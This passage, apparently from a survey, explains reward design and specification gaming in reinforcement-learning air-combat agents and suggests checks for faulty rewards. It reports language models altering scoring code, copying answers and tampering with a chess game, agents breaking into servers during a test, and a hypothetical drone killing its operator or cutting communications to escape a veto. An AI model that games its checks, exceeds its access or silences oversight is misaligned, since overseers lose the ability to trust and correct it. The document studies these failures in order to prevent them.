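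Learned agents may also reach operational aircraft through the Air Force's programme for uncrewed fighters that will accompany crewed ones. In February 2026 the Air Force began to fly software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace on two prototypes. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) explains that this software handles the mission, initially the use of weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, while separate software flies the aircraft. A reward for the mission software would therefore concern decisions such as when to fire, and would have little need for terms that teach an agent to handle the controls. The companies may not use learned policies for all of these decisions.

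Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights with AI-enabled aircraft had become routine by September 2026, and that combat beyond visual range was the next step. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme will use the VENOM aircraft for this. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that the tests would progress from single aircraft to several flying together (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

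Both changes make rewards harder to design. An agent that fires a missile from far away may wait a minute or more for the result, and good aim at launch predicts the outcome much less reliably than it does with a gun. Aircraft that learn together can also settle into an inferior arrangement, as Devlin and Kudenko's agents did. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remained about how such agents would perform, and whether people could trust them, in the confusion of a real war.

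## Cases where a policy optimised the wrong thing

Researchers have collected many examples of agents that earned high rewards by doing something their designers did not want. Most of the well-known ones come from games and simple simulations, and a few from air combat. Agents do this in four main ways. They collect a shaping term for its own sake, maximise a score that leaves out something people care about, exploit a flaw in the simulator, or learn from a penalty to avoid the task altogether. The right fix depends on which of these happened, so rewriting a shaping term will not help much if the agent has found a bug in the flight model.

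### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point.

Riding a circle with a radius of 30 m takes the bicycle 60 m closer to a distant goal and then 60 m back. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for riding away, 17 laps earn slightly more than riding a kilometre to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that such circles are also physically very stable, which probably made them easy to find. If the agent lost as much reward for riding away as it gained for riding closer, the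 net reward for each lap would be zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a similar failure in their 1999 paper. David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded a football-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession is important in football. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. With a potential-based reward for possession, the robot would have lost the reward from each touch when it lost contact.

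In a dogfight, a policy that optimises the wrong thing could repeatedly slip in and out of a good position, or trail its opponent forever without shooting. In the introduction to the thesis *ACE*, Greco warns that poorly structured dense rewards can produce "safe orbiting" or indecisive chasing. The warning is general and does not describe a particular agent.

An agent that earns a reward for flying the wrong way has not necessarily found a loophole, however. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, point out that this can happen with correct potential-based shaping in air combat. Let the potential be $-d$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in kilometres. The shaping reward for a step from distance $d$ to distance $d'$ is then

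$$F = \gamma(-d') - (-d) = d - \gamma d'.$$

Suppose an aircraft is 50 km from its target and flies 0.3 km per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. It earns $50 - 0.99 \times 49.7 = 0.80$ for flying straight towards the target, but still earns $50 - 0.99 \times 50.3 = 0.20$ for flying straight away. The best policy is unaffected because the terms still cancel over the whole flight. With a positive potential, a distant agent can instead lose reward for approaching.

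Källström and Heintz add that the length of a step matters. If the same aircraft makes 50 decisions a second instead of one, it moves only 6 m per step and earns 0.506 for approaching and 0.494 for fleeing. A neural network could easily miss this difference. Raising the discount factor to 0.9998, which gives the same discount per second, restores the original ratio of about four to one. A designer who saw an agent earn reward while fleeing might wrongly blame the shaping and replace it with something worse.

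### Following the target without hitting it

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that pursued its opponent without shooting it down. The simulated aircraft carries one missile. It has to chase an opponent, lock on by keeping it within 15 degrees and between 100 and 3,000 m away for five seconds, and then launch. The opponent flies straight, weaves or circles, depending on the test.

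The agent receives 800 for a missile hit. At every step it incurs one penalty proportional to its distance to the opponent and another proportional to the angle between its direction of flight and the opponent. It also loses 4 per step outside a band of permitted altitudes and 6 for launching a missile. The table shows results against the circling opponent, averaged over the best result from each of four training runs. Behaviour cloning means copying an expert's recorded actions, here those of a rule-based program.

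| Method | Fights with a missile hit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic | 0% | −1,198 |
| Soft actor-critic | 76% | −2,030 |
| Behaviour cloning | 65% | −3,055 |
| The expert itself | 100% | −931 |

Distributional soft actor-critic, a variant that estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average, never hit the opponent. Yet its return was almost the same as that of the method that hit the opponent in 96.5 per cent of fights, and far better than that of behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues explain that the distributional agents tracked the opponent closely, which limited their penalties. The cloned agents tended to lose control once their errors accumulated.

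The bonus for a hit was too small to give agents that hit the opponent a much higher total reward than agents that only followed it. Li and colleagues' method earned about 772 per fight from hits, so its other rewards must have totalled about −1,959. The agents that only followed the opponent lost 1,198. Hitting a circling opponent therefore brought about 760 more in penalties than only following it, nearly as much as the bonus. Discounting reduces the bonus further during training. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a hit 500 steps away is worth about 5, and a fight against the circling opponent can last 1,900 steps.

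The reward was not the only cause, since ordinary soft actor-critic learned to hit the opponent in most fights with the same reward. The distributional version may never have found the right moment to launch. The failure was visible because Li and colleagues reported hits as well as returns. To fix this, they kept the reward unchanged and had the agent imitate 20 successful flights by the expert while it learned.

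The launch penalty would also do little to stop an agent from wasting its missile. Since a hit earns 800 points and a launch loses 6, firing immediately has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 0.75 per cent. The agent has to learn that a poor shot uses up its only missile, and it can learn this only after experiencing some good shots.

### Ramming

Li and colleagues report that trained agents had mastered two ways to bring down the opponent, hitting it with a missile and ramming it. They learned to ram even though it earned less, since the agent receives the reward of 800 only for a missile hit.

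The shaping terms suggest why the agent rams its opponent. The distance penalty is smallest at zero distance, and the angle penalty is smallest when the agent flies straight at its opponent, so an agent that minimises both will eventually collide with a slower aircraft. If the angle is in radians, turning 30 degrees aside to avoid the collision adds about 5 per step to the angle penalty, while closing the last 100 m reduces the distance penalty by only 0.01. The incentive to ram therefore comes mainly from the angle penalty, which is supposed to help with aiming.

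Ramming also stops the penalties if it ends the fight, as a missile kill does. An agent that has already fired and missed can no longer earn the 800, so a quick collision may be its best remaining result.

Withholding the success reward made ramming less attractive than a missile hit, but still no worse than continuing to follow the opponent. A collision penalty larger than the penalties the agent expects from the rest of the fight would make ramming the worse option. Designers could also stop reducing the distance penalty once the agent is within missile range, so it has no reason to come closer.

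Li and colleagues count only missile hits in their success rate. If they had counted every destroyed opponent, an agent that always rammed its opponent would have scored 100 per cent. An air force might accept losing a cheap drone this way but not a crewed fighter, so whether ramming is a failure depends on the value of the aircraft and any crew, which the reward leaves out.

### Scores that leave something out

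In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

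The game's designers presumably added the targets to make the race more interesting, and the points worked well enough for human players. People also know that a race has a finish, but the agent had only the score. OpenAI suggested using demonstrations or human feedback to convey such goals. Rewarding progress around the course would have been a simpler fix for this game.

Air-combat scores leave things out too, such as the risk of collision in the head-on attacks that won AlphaDogfight. The hard deck might also reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent could win by luring opponents below it without learning to aim. When Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of PHANG-MAN, 86 of the 2,189 wins, or about 4 per cent, came from an opponent hitting the deck. No version won more than six of its 100 fights against any one opponent this way.

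None of PHANG-MAN's reward terms depended on the opponent's height, so the agent had no direct incentive to cause these crashes. An agent rewarded only for winning would have had that incentive. Forcing an opponent into the ground is a legitimate tactic against a capable pilot, but a training opponent that often crashes by itself would make an agent look better than it is. Pope and colleagues counted wins by gun and wins by deck separately, which makes this easy to detect.

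### Flaws in the simulator

An agent can learn to exploit a simulator's bugs just as it learns to use the intended physics. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found an example in Riverraid, an arcade game in which the player flies a plane over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. They rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level while the game keeps running. The stationary plane met no enemies, so these agents earned a high reward without playing.

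Most of the larger networks learned to fly skilfully under this reward and earned more points in the original game, so the reward was not absurd. A better reward might have made the bug less useful, but the direct solution is to fix the simulator or end any game in which the plane stops moving.

Dogfight simulators also have simplifications that an agent could exploit. In AlphaDogfight, the gun does no damage at less than 500 ft, so an aircraft that stayed 400 ft from its opponent would be safe from gunfire, though in reality it would be in great danger of a collision. An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a simulator that has no bugs, as PHANG-MAN may have done from the tenfold health used in its training.

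Agents can also learn to leave the area they are meant to stay in. Pan and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the hiding agents learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. When Selmonaj and colleagues trained aircraft to attack, they set an especially high penalty for leaving the combat area because agents may cross its boundary only rarely. A larger penalty makes each crossing count for more in training, but it has no effect on an agent that has never reached the boundary.

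### Playing not to lose

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased its measure of progress. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and never resumed. The program did not use reinforcement learning, but an agent that is penalised for losing has the same incentive to stall if it can delay the end of a fight.

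Greco's dogfight experiments may include a case of this. Two simulated F-16s learned by self-play under one of two rewards. In the zero-sum version, each aircraft gets a score at every step for its angle, its distance, how fast it closes in and whether it has the other in its gun zone. Its reward is a compressed form of the difference between the two scores,

$$r_0 = \tanh\big(2\,(s_0 - s_1)\big), \qquad r_1 = -r_0,$$

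where $\tanh$ is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the version that is not zero-sum, each aircraft earns its own reward for position, 4 more for each step with the opponent in its gun zone, 30 for a hit and 250 for destroying the opponent. In both versions an aircraft loses 5,000 if it flies too low or too high. The zero-sum version also gives 5,000 to the other aircraft.

Greco then tested the trained pairs in ten runs each. The table gives the average number of shots that each aircraft landed.

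| What the agents observe | Reward | Training episodes | First aircraft | Second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft | Zero-sum | about 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Both aircraft | Not zero-sum | about 2,500 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Own aircraft only | Zero-sum | about 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Own aircraft only | Not zero-sum | about 2,500 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Both aircraft | Not zero-sum | about 55,000 | 15.0 | 1.7 |

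Agents trained on the zero-sum reward never landed a shot. Greco suggests that they either could not reach a firing position reliably or had learned to avoid a decisive loss instead of trying to win. Switching to the other reward fixed this, and a longer training run then produced one clearly dominant aircraft.

The tanh compression may matter more than the purely competitive form of the reward, which Greco blames. An aircraft directly behind its opponent, with its nose on it, has the best possible angle and its opponent the worst. The angle term alone makes their scores differ by 1.4, so the reward is $\tanh(2.8) = 0.993$. Getting the opponent into the gun zone adds 1.2 to the difference and raises the reward to $\tanh(5.2) = 0.9999$. An aircraft with a perfect angle therefore gains less than 1 per cent by getting its opponent into the gun zone, apart from a separate bonus for an eventual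 kill. Under the other reward, the gun zone adds 4 per step to a position reward of at most 1.

A zero-sum reward without this compression would test Greco's explanation better. One such reward is the first aircraft's uncompressed score minus the second's, which retains the full value of the gun zone.

The size of the crash penalty may also have encouraged caution. The fights Greco plots last about 2,000 steps, so even an aircraft that held a perfect advantage throughout would earn less than the 5,000 it would get if the other aircraft crashed. But crashing carries the same penalty under both rewards, so the penalty alone cannot explain why only the two zero-sum pairs failed to land a shot.

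The gun zones also differ. The zero-sum reward's zone reaches 900 m and extends 15 degrees from the nose, while the other reward's zone reaches 1,500 m and extends 30 degrees, which makes its volume about 18 times as large. If Greco counted shots with each reward's own zone, some of the difference comes from the larger zone being easier to hit. Greco also used a single fixed random seed where possible, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often another training run would turn out the same way.

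In a simpler task in the same thesis, avoidance was a temporary stage. An aircraft had to reach a point in space before time ran out and lost reward for flying too low or too high. Early in training, the crash rate fell almost to zero while the share of flights that ran out of time rose sharply, because the agents had learned to stay in the air but not yet to reach the target. Agents with some memory of earlier observations later improved considerably, but those without it continued to lag. Early avoidance may therefore disappear with more training, and designers should check whether it is declining before they change the reward.

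### What happens when agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues showed that better training can make these problems worse. They built nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and measured them on the true objective. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

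Optimising five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the true objective. In four of these five cases, performance fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

Their clearest example is a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true objective was a short average journey, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. Suppose that merging slows 20 cars from 25 to 22 metres a second and that the merging car also travels at 22, so the average speed is 22. If the merging car stays still and the others continue at 25, the average is 23.8, so the agent earns more reward by never merging.

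Agents that were more capable in other ways also did worse on the true objective. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its reward stayed about the same but it did worse on the true objective. In Riverraid, agents with too small a penalty for jerky movement at first improved on both the reward and the true objective, then got worse on the true objective with more training, so a designer who stopped early would have seen no problem.

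The same could happen in air combat. A clumsy agent may be unable to hold its opponent in its sights for long, so a reward that favours slow kills does little harm at first. A better agent can hold its aim from far away and collect that reward. Pope and colleagues raised one policy's control rate from 10 to 50 Hz. A change like that could expose a fault in the reward that the slower policy could not exploit, but they did not test this.

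Pan and colleagues also found that a faulty reward can harm the true objective even when the two are positively correlated. Over 30 runs of a given policy, the correlation was usually positive, though weaker for trained agents than for barely trained ones. So even if good angles correlate with wins among early agents, maximising good angles may not produce wins.

The experiments show that greater ability can make reward hacking worse, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and four of the nine did not lead to a worse result. Two of those four were in Riverraid, where larger networks did well on both rewards when they did not exploit the bug.

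The same problem occurs in language models, which can sometimes read or change the files used to score them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models given programming tasks had altered scoring code or copied stored answers. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) asked models to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to obtain information about the test. A dogfight policy that outputs only four flight controls cannot edit its score, but it can exploit any simulator error it can trigger by flying.

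### Why failures can go unpublished

The number of published failures is a poor guide to how often air-combat rewards go wrong. Researchers tend to mention failures only in passing, as Li and colleagues do with ramming. A paper that presents a new algorithm usually gives the final reward, and researchers may regard earlier versions as ordinary debugging. Pope and colleagues, for example, did not publish the complaints that led them to revise their rewards.

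Some failures may go unnoticed. If Li and colleagues had reported only average returns, the agents that never hit a circling opponent would have looked as good as the best ones. A team that measures only wins could miss that its agent wins by ramming.

Air forces and their contractors also have reasons to keep failures secret. An opponent who knows that an agent breaks off at a certain distance can exploit this, and a company that hopes to sell its agent gains little by describing how it failed. Failures are therefore less likely to be published for agents close to military use, where a bad reward would do the most harm.

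A paper could report an abandoned reward in little space by giving the formula, what the agent did, the measurement or recording that revealed the problem, and the change that fixed it. Other teams could then test whether the same fault appears in their simulators.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of reward hacking in military aviation describes events that did not happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. The operator sometimes forbade a strike that would have earned points, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for killing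 the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

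The story does show how a score can omit something essential. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for destroying each of ten missile sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator and then destroys every site, it earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 50, which is less than the drone earns by obeying, but it can still earn 100 by destroying the tower instead. The penalty covers only one way of silencing the operator, and the drone still earns more by silencing the operator in a way that avoids the penalty.

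A better reward would give points only for strikes that the operator has approved. The drone would still earn 70 points by obeying, but none after cutting itself off from the operator. The story also depends on the drone being allowed to fire unless someone stops it. If its software prevented it from firing without explicit approval, silencing the operator would not give it more targets.

The thought experiment cannot show how likely such behaviour is, or that any trained agent has discovered it. To learn it by trial and error, an agent would have to attack the operator or the tower in simulation and earn more points as a result. This is possible only in a simulator where both can be destroyed and their loss stops the operator's orders. Li and colleagues, Greco, and Pope and colleagues simulated dogfights with no operator whose orders an agent could block.

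## Reviews of reward design and ways to check a reward

Designers can catch many of these faults before training by calculating what a reward formula favours. Reviewers of air-combat research differ in how much attention they give to such formulas. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based air combat maneuver decision-making*, call reward design the core of the field and say that hundreds of related papers appeared in the previous five years. They also publish code for a dogfighting agent that others can adapt with small changes. This saves newcomers work, but they inherit the reward's faults if they copy it.

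Later surveys focus on other questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found 3 papers from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. It compares agents by whether they fight alone or in teams, whether they set the controls directly, what their sensors detect and whether the software is public. It does not compare them by reward.

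Gorton, Strand and Bråthen wrote *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* with pilot training in mind. Their second survey on the subject, *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training* (Strand, Gorton and Bråthen, 2025), recommends common standards, layered policies, and more work on teams and on combat beyond visual range. None of these recommendations concerns reward design, although an agent rewarded only for winning can make a poor training opponent.

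### An audit of driving rewards

Researchers have examined rewards for self-driving cars in more detail. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They developed eight checks for a reward and found that most of the published rewards failed several.

| Question | Result |
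|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does the paper separate shaping from the true reward? | Yes in 0 of 8 |
| Does staying parked earn more than crashing halfway? | Yes in 2 of 9 |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than a drunk teenager's? | Yes in 0 of 9 |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | Yes in 8 of 8 |
| Does the paper fully describe the learning problem? | Yes in 1 of 10 |

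The totals differ because some questions applied only to papers that used reward shaping, or needed information that not every team supplied. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards are a poor test of it.

A car that is rewarded for progress can earn more by crashing than by staying parked. If it earns 1 for every metre travelled and loses 100 for a collision, crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns it 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked earns nothing. The equivalent test in air combat compares the total reward for a fight that the agent loses after a long spell in a good position with the total for a fight that it avoids.

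Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving earns as much as staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do and still earn at least as much by driving as by staying parked. The same calculation gives the break-even chance of winning an attack in air combat.

A realistic collision penalty might teach an untrained car never to move, just as heavy losses can teach an agent to avoid combat. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The reduced penalty is temporary, like the expert terms that Zhu and colleagues faded out.

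The audit covers too few papers to measure how common such faults are in driving research, and it does not cover air combat. But air-combat designers also face delayed results and competing aims, and they can apply the same checks to their reward formulas.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Trial and error is common outside driving research too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then tested whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm also works with others.

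The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, trained ten Q-learning agents for each setting, and counted the steps without hunger. In further experiments, they varied the algorithm. Some rewards that did well in one setting did badly in another, and the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. A reward can therefore overfit to the algorithm and settings used to design it, and lose its advantage when designers change either.

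They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Sixty-eight per cent overfitted the reward to their algorithm and settings, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Many had rated each situation by itself, but the agent adds up rewards over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as having eaten, the agent can stay at the water and drink. Even 0.9 times as much could keep it there, because after going to the food it soon gets thirsty and has to walk back. The pursuer that never shoots has the same kind of reward.

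Overfitting the reward matters for the many air-combat papers that compare a new algorithm with older ones. Designers who tune the reward while developing their own algorithm may give it an advantage, even if the older algorithms train on the same reward. A fairer comparison would tune the reward separately for each algorithm and score all of them on wins.

Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for shaping terms that designers keep separate from the true reward. They also accept changes to the true reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something about the task that the designers had overlooked.

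### How many steps of shaping equal a win

One quick check for a shaped reward is to divide the reward for a win, $W$, by the most that the shaping terms can pay per step, $s$:

$$N = \frac{W}{s}.$$

$N$ is the number of steps at the maximum shaping reward that add up to the reward for one win. If a fight can last much longer than $N$ steps, the agent may earn more by holding a good position than by winning.

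Four recent papers show how well this works on published rewards. In *Light Aircraft Game*, Cao (2025) trained teams of two aircraft in a simulator of that name. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a jet in a two-dimensional simulation to hit a target while fighting or evading an enemy. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* presents ACE-MAPPO, a method for two-against-two missile fights. In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a similar scenario and the same formulas for position and missile threats. The last two papers share several researchers, so the four rewards are not an independent sample of current practice.

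| Reward | Result reward | Dense terms and weights | Potential-based? | Steps per win | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | 200 per kill, −200 for being shot down or crashing | Position, weight not given; penalties for flying low or too slowly | No | Unknown | Not given |
| Kar and colleagues | 200 for hitting the target, −1,000 for failure | Up to 2.9 per step at a constant distance; extra for approaching | No | 69 | 2,000 steps |
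| ACE-MAPPO | 1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a loss, weight 0.3 | Position, weight 0.4; missile threat, weight 0.3 | No | At least 750 | 15 minutes |
| DRG-MAPPO | Wins, losses, kills and deaths, sizes not given | Position and missile threat, weights not given; boundary penalty | No | Unknown | 800 seconds |

For ACE-MAPPO, a win is worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. The position term is

$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)e^{-d/D_{\max}},$$

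where $\theta$ is the track angle in radians, measured from the direction of travel, $d$ is the distance to the opponent and $D_{\max}$ is a reference distance. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the agent earns at most 0.4 per step, and 300/0.4 = 750. But the term reaches 1 only when the agent points at an opponent zero metres away. At half the reference distance, a win equals about 1,240 steps, and at the full reference distance about 2,040.

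The published settings omit the length of a step. With the 0.4-second interval that Sun and Tan use in their simulator's supplied scenarios, a 15-minute fight would have 2,250 steps, three times 750. The aircraft would need about nine of those minutes to meet, because they start near opposite ends of a 200 km area at 180 metres a second. About 860 steps would remain for close pursuit, so even a nearly perfect position would barely earn more than a win.

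The rule for ending a fight creates a bigger problem, because the team with more surviving aircraft wins when time runs out. A team can therefore shoot down one opponent, follow the other until the end, and collect both the 300 and the position reward. Without discounting, this earns more than finishing the fight early, however large the reward for winning is.

ACE-MAPPO won about 90 per cent of its fights late in training, so the reward did not prevent it from learning to win. But the win rate includes wins decided at the time limit, so the average length of won fights would help show whether the agents delayed the second kill.

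Shaping also affects ACE-MAPPO's choice between policies. Every 20 training episodes, the method tests five mutated copies of the current policy in ten fights each. If the best copy's average team reward is more than 5 points higher, the method moves the current policy towards it. Without discounting, two aircraft can gain 5 points from seven more steps in a perfect position, while turning one draw in ten into a win adds 60. A copy can therefore pass this test without winning more fights.

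Discounting changes the result of the steps-per-win check. Perfect shaping forever is worth $s/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds an immediate win if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > N.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the left side is 100, so a reward with $N = 750$ favours an immediate win. With a factor of 0.999, the left side is 1,000, and the same reward favours collecting shaping rewards endlessly. The published settings for ACE-MAPPO do not include the discount factor either. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they check a reward, because designers usually add it to help the agent learn, not because they care less about later results. The undiscounted result tests whether the reward describes the task, but the discounted result is a better guide to what the agent will do.

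Kar and colleagues' reward fails both versions. Their jet earns 2.9 per step if it circles the target at a constant distance, inside the firing zone and with the enemy in sight. After 69 steps it has earned as much as the 200 it gets for hitting the target, and with their discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 290. Yet the trained agent succeeded in 82.5 per cent of 1,000 test episodes. One likely reason is that the enemy may shoot down a jet that stays nearby. With no enemy in sight, the jet earns only 1.4 per step, so circling forever is worth 140, which is less than an immediate hit. A low number of steps per win is therefore a reason to check for loitering, but it does not prove that the agent will loiter.

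For DRG-MAPPO, the check gives only a condition. If the agents decide every 0.4 seconds, an 800-second fight has 2,000 steps, so the reward for a win would have to be more than 2,000 times the weight of the position term to outweigh a whole fight of perfect positioning. Liu and colleagues separately trained part of the network to predict which enemy to attack first, instead of adding reward terms for teamwork. The training labels came from a formula based on distance, radar locks and missiles already in flight. Expert knowledge used this way can guide learning without changing what the reward favours.

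### Logging each term

Researchers usually plot only the total reward, which does not show how much each term contributed. Cao's highest average return in missile combat was 1,090. If these were fights of two against two, as Cao's description suggests, killing both opponents would earn 400. Even if both teammates received credit for each kill and Cao summed their rewards, kills would account for only 800. At least 290 must then have come from elsewhere, and position is the only other positive term that Cao describes. In the task without weapons, however, returns never exceeded 32. Recording each term separately would show whether the missile agents earned most of their reward from kills or position.

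Sun and Tan's simulator can report each term of its reward separately. The terms cover geometry, speed, survival, missile use and the final result, and each is multiplied by its own weight. A designer can then see whether position rewards are rising while wins stay flat. Setting a weight to zero switches a term off, which makes it easy to train an agent without that term for comparison. The comparison still needs several training runs per reward.

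A log covers only the terms that the designers included. If no term measures the risk of collision, an agent that rams its opponents may leave nothing unusual in the log.

### Explaining a choice by its rewards

A log records past rewards, but an agent chooses actions for their expected future rewards. Reward decomposition splits that expectation into parts. Instead of one critic for the total, designers train one for each reward term. If all of them evaluate the same policy, their estimates add up to the usual Q-value:

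$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j(s,a).$$

For the pursuer with a bonus of 0.2 per step and a reward of 10 for a kill, perfectly trained critics would give these values:

| Action | From the bonus | From the kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trailing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Shoot | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent trails its opponent entirely because of the bonus, so the designer knows which term to change. Real critics make errors, particularly about actions the agent rarely tries, so small differences between their estimates may mean nothing.

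Kar and colleagues used a simpler comparison. For each action their agent chose, they calculated the average reward each alternative would have earned. Shooting and turning left earned more than the alternatives, and they concluded that these choices were optimal. The comparison appears to use the reward from a single step, so it would undervalue an action that earns less now but leads to a win later.

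Both methods explain the agent's choices in terms of its reward, so a well-trained agent will look sensible even if the reward is wrong. A person still has to judge whether the explanation fits the purpose of the fight.

### Ranking fights

Experts often find it hard to score a fight but easy to say which of two fights was better. Designers can therefore check a reward before any training by asking an expert to rank some recorded or invented fights, then comparing that ranking with the total reward for each fight.

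The table applies this to ACE-MAPPO's reward. It covers one aircraft's rewards over the last 860 steps, after the two sides have met, and leaves out discounting and missile threats. While the aircraft follows an opponent, the position term averages 0.5, which earns the aircraft 0.2 per step.

| Fight | Plausible expert ranking | Result reward | Position reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team destroys both opponents at once | 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
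| Team destroys one and follows the other until time runs out | 2 | 300 | 172 | 472 |
| Team follows the opponents without a kill and draws | 3 | 0 | 172 | 172 |
| Team loses both aircraft at once | 4 | −300 | 0 | −300 |

The reward ranks five of the six possible pairs of fights in the same order as the expert. But it puts the wrong fight first, and this error matters most because an agent that maximises reward will aim for whichever fight ranks highest. High overall agreement can hide this error.

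*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences. It warns that the result may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them.

This check also covers only the fights chosen for it. Fights flown by early agents may not include a long, steady pursuit, because those agents cannot fly one. Designers should add fights in which an agent exploits the reward, much as Knox and colleagues compared a crash with a parked car. Experts can also miss a fault that looks like good flying, which is a risk in the playback reviews that PHANG-MAN's team used.

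### Testing on wins against unseen opponents

Counting wins avoids judging an agent by the reward it trained on, but the win rate depends on the opponents. DRG-MAPPO reached a win rate of 87 per cent in training and averaged 69.9 per cent in a tournament against agents trained with other algorithms. Each pairing had 200 fights, so chance alone could move a pairing's win rate by up to about seven percentage points either way.

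The tournament is a reasonable test of the algorithm but a weak test of the reward, because agents trained on the same reward may share the same bad behaviour. Testing the reward requires opponents trained on a different reward, or scripted opponents not used in training. Sun and Tan's simulator includes several scripted opponents, among them an aggressive one and one that keeps its distance. The opponent that keeps its distance could expose an agent that follows without attacking.

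Test results also depend on the aircraft. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16 and tested it in 960 fights on each of five aircraft, with flight controls adjusted to each one. It won 53 per cent of its fights in the F-16, 22 per cent in the F/A-18 and 80 per cent in the F-22. A rule-based program also did much worse in the F/A-18 than in the F-22, so the aircraft itself explains part of the difference. A designer who compares two rewards needs to use the same aircraft, opponents and starting positions for both.

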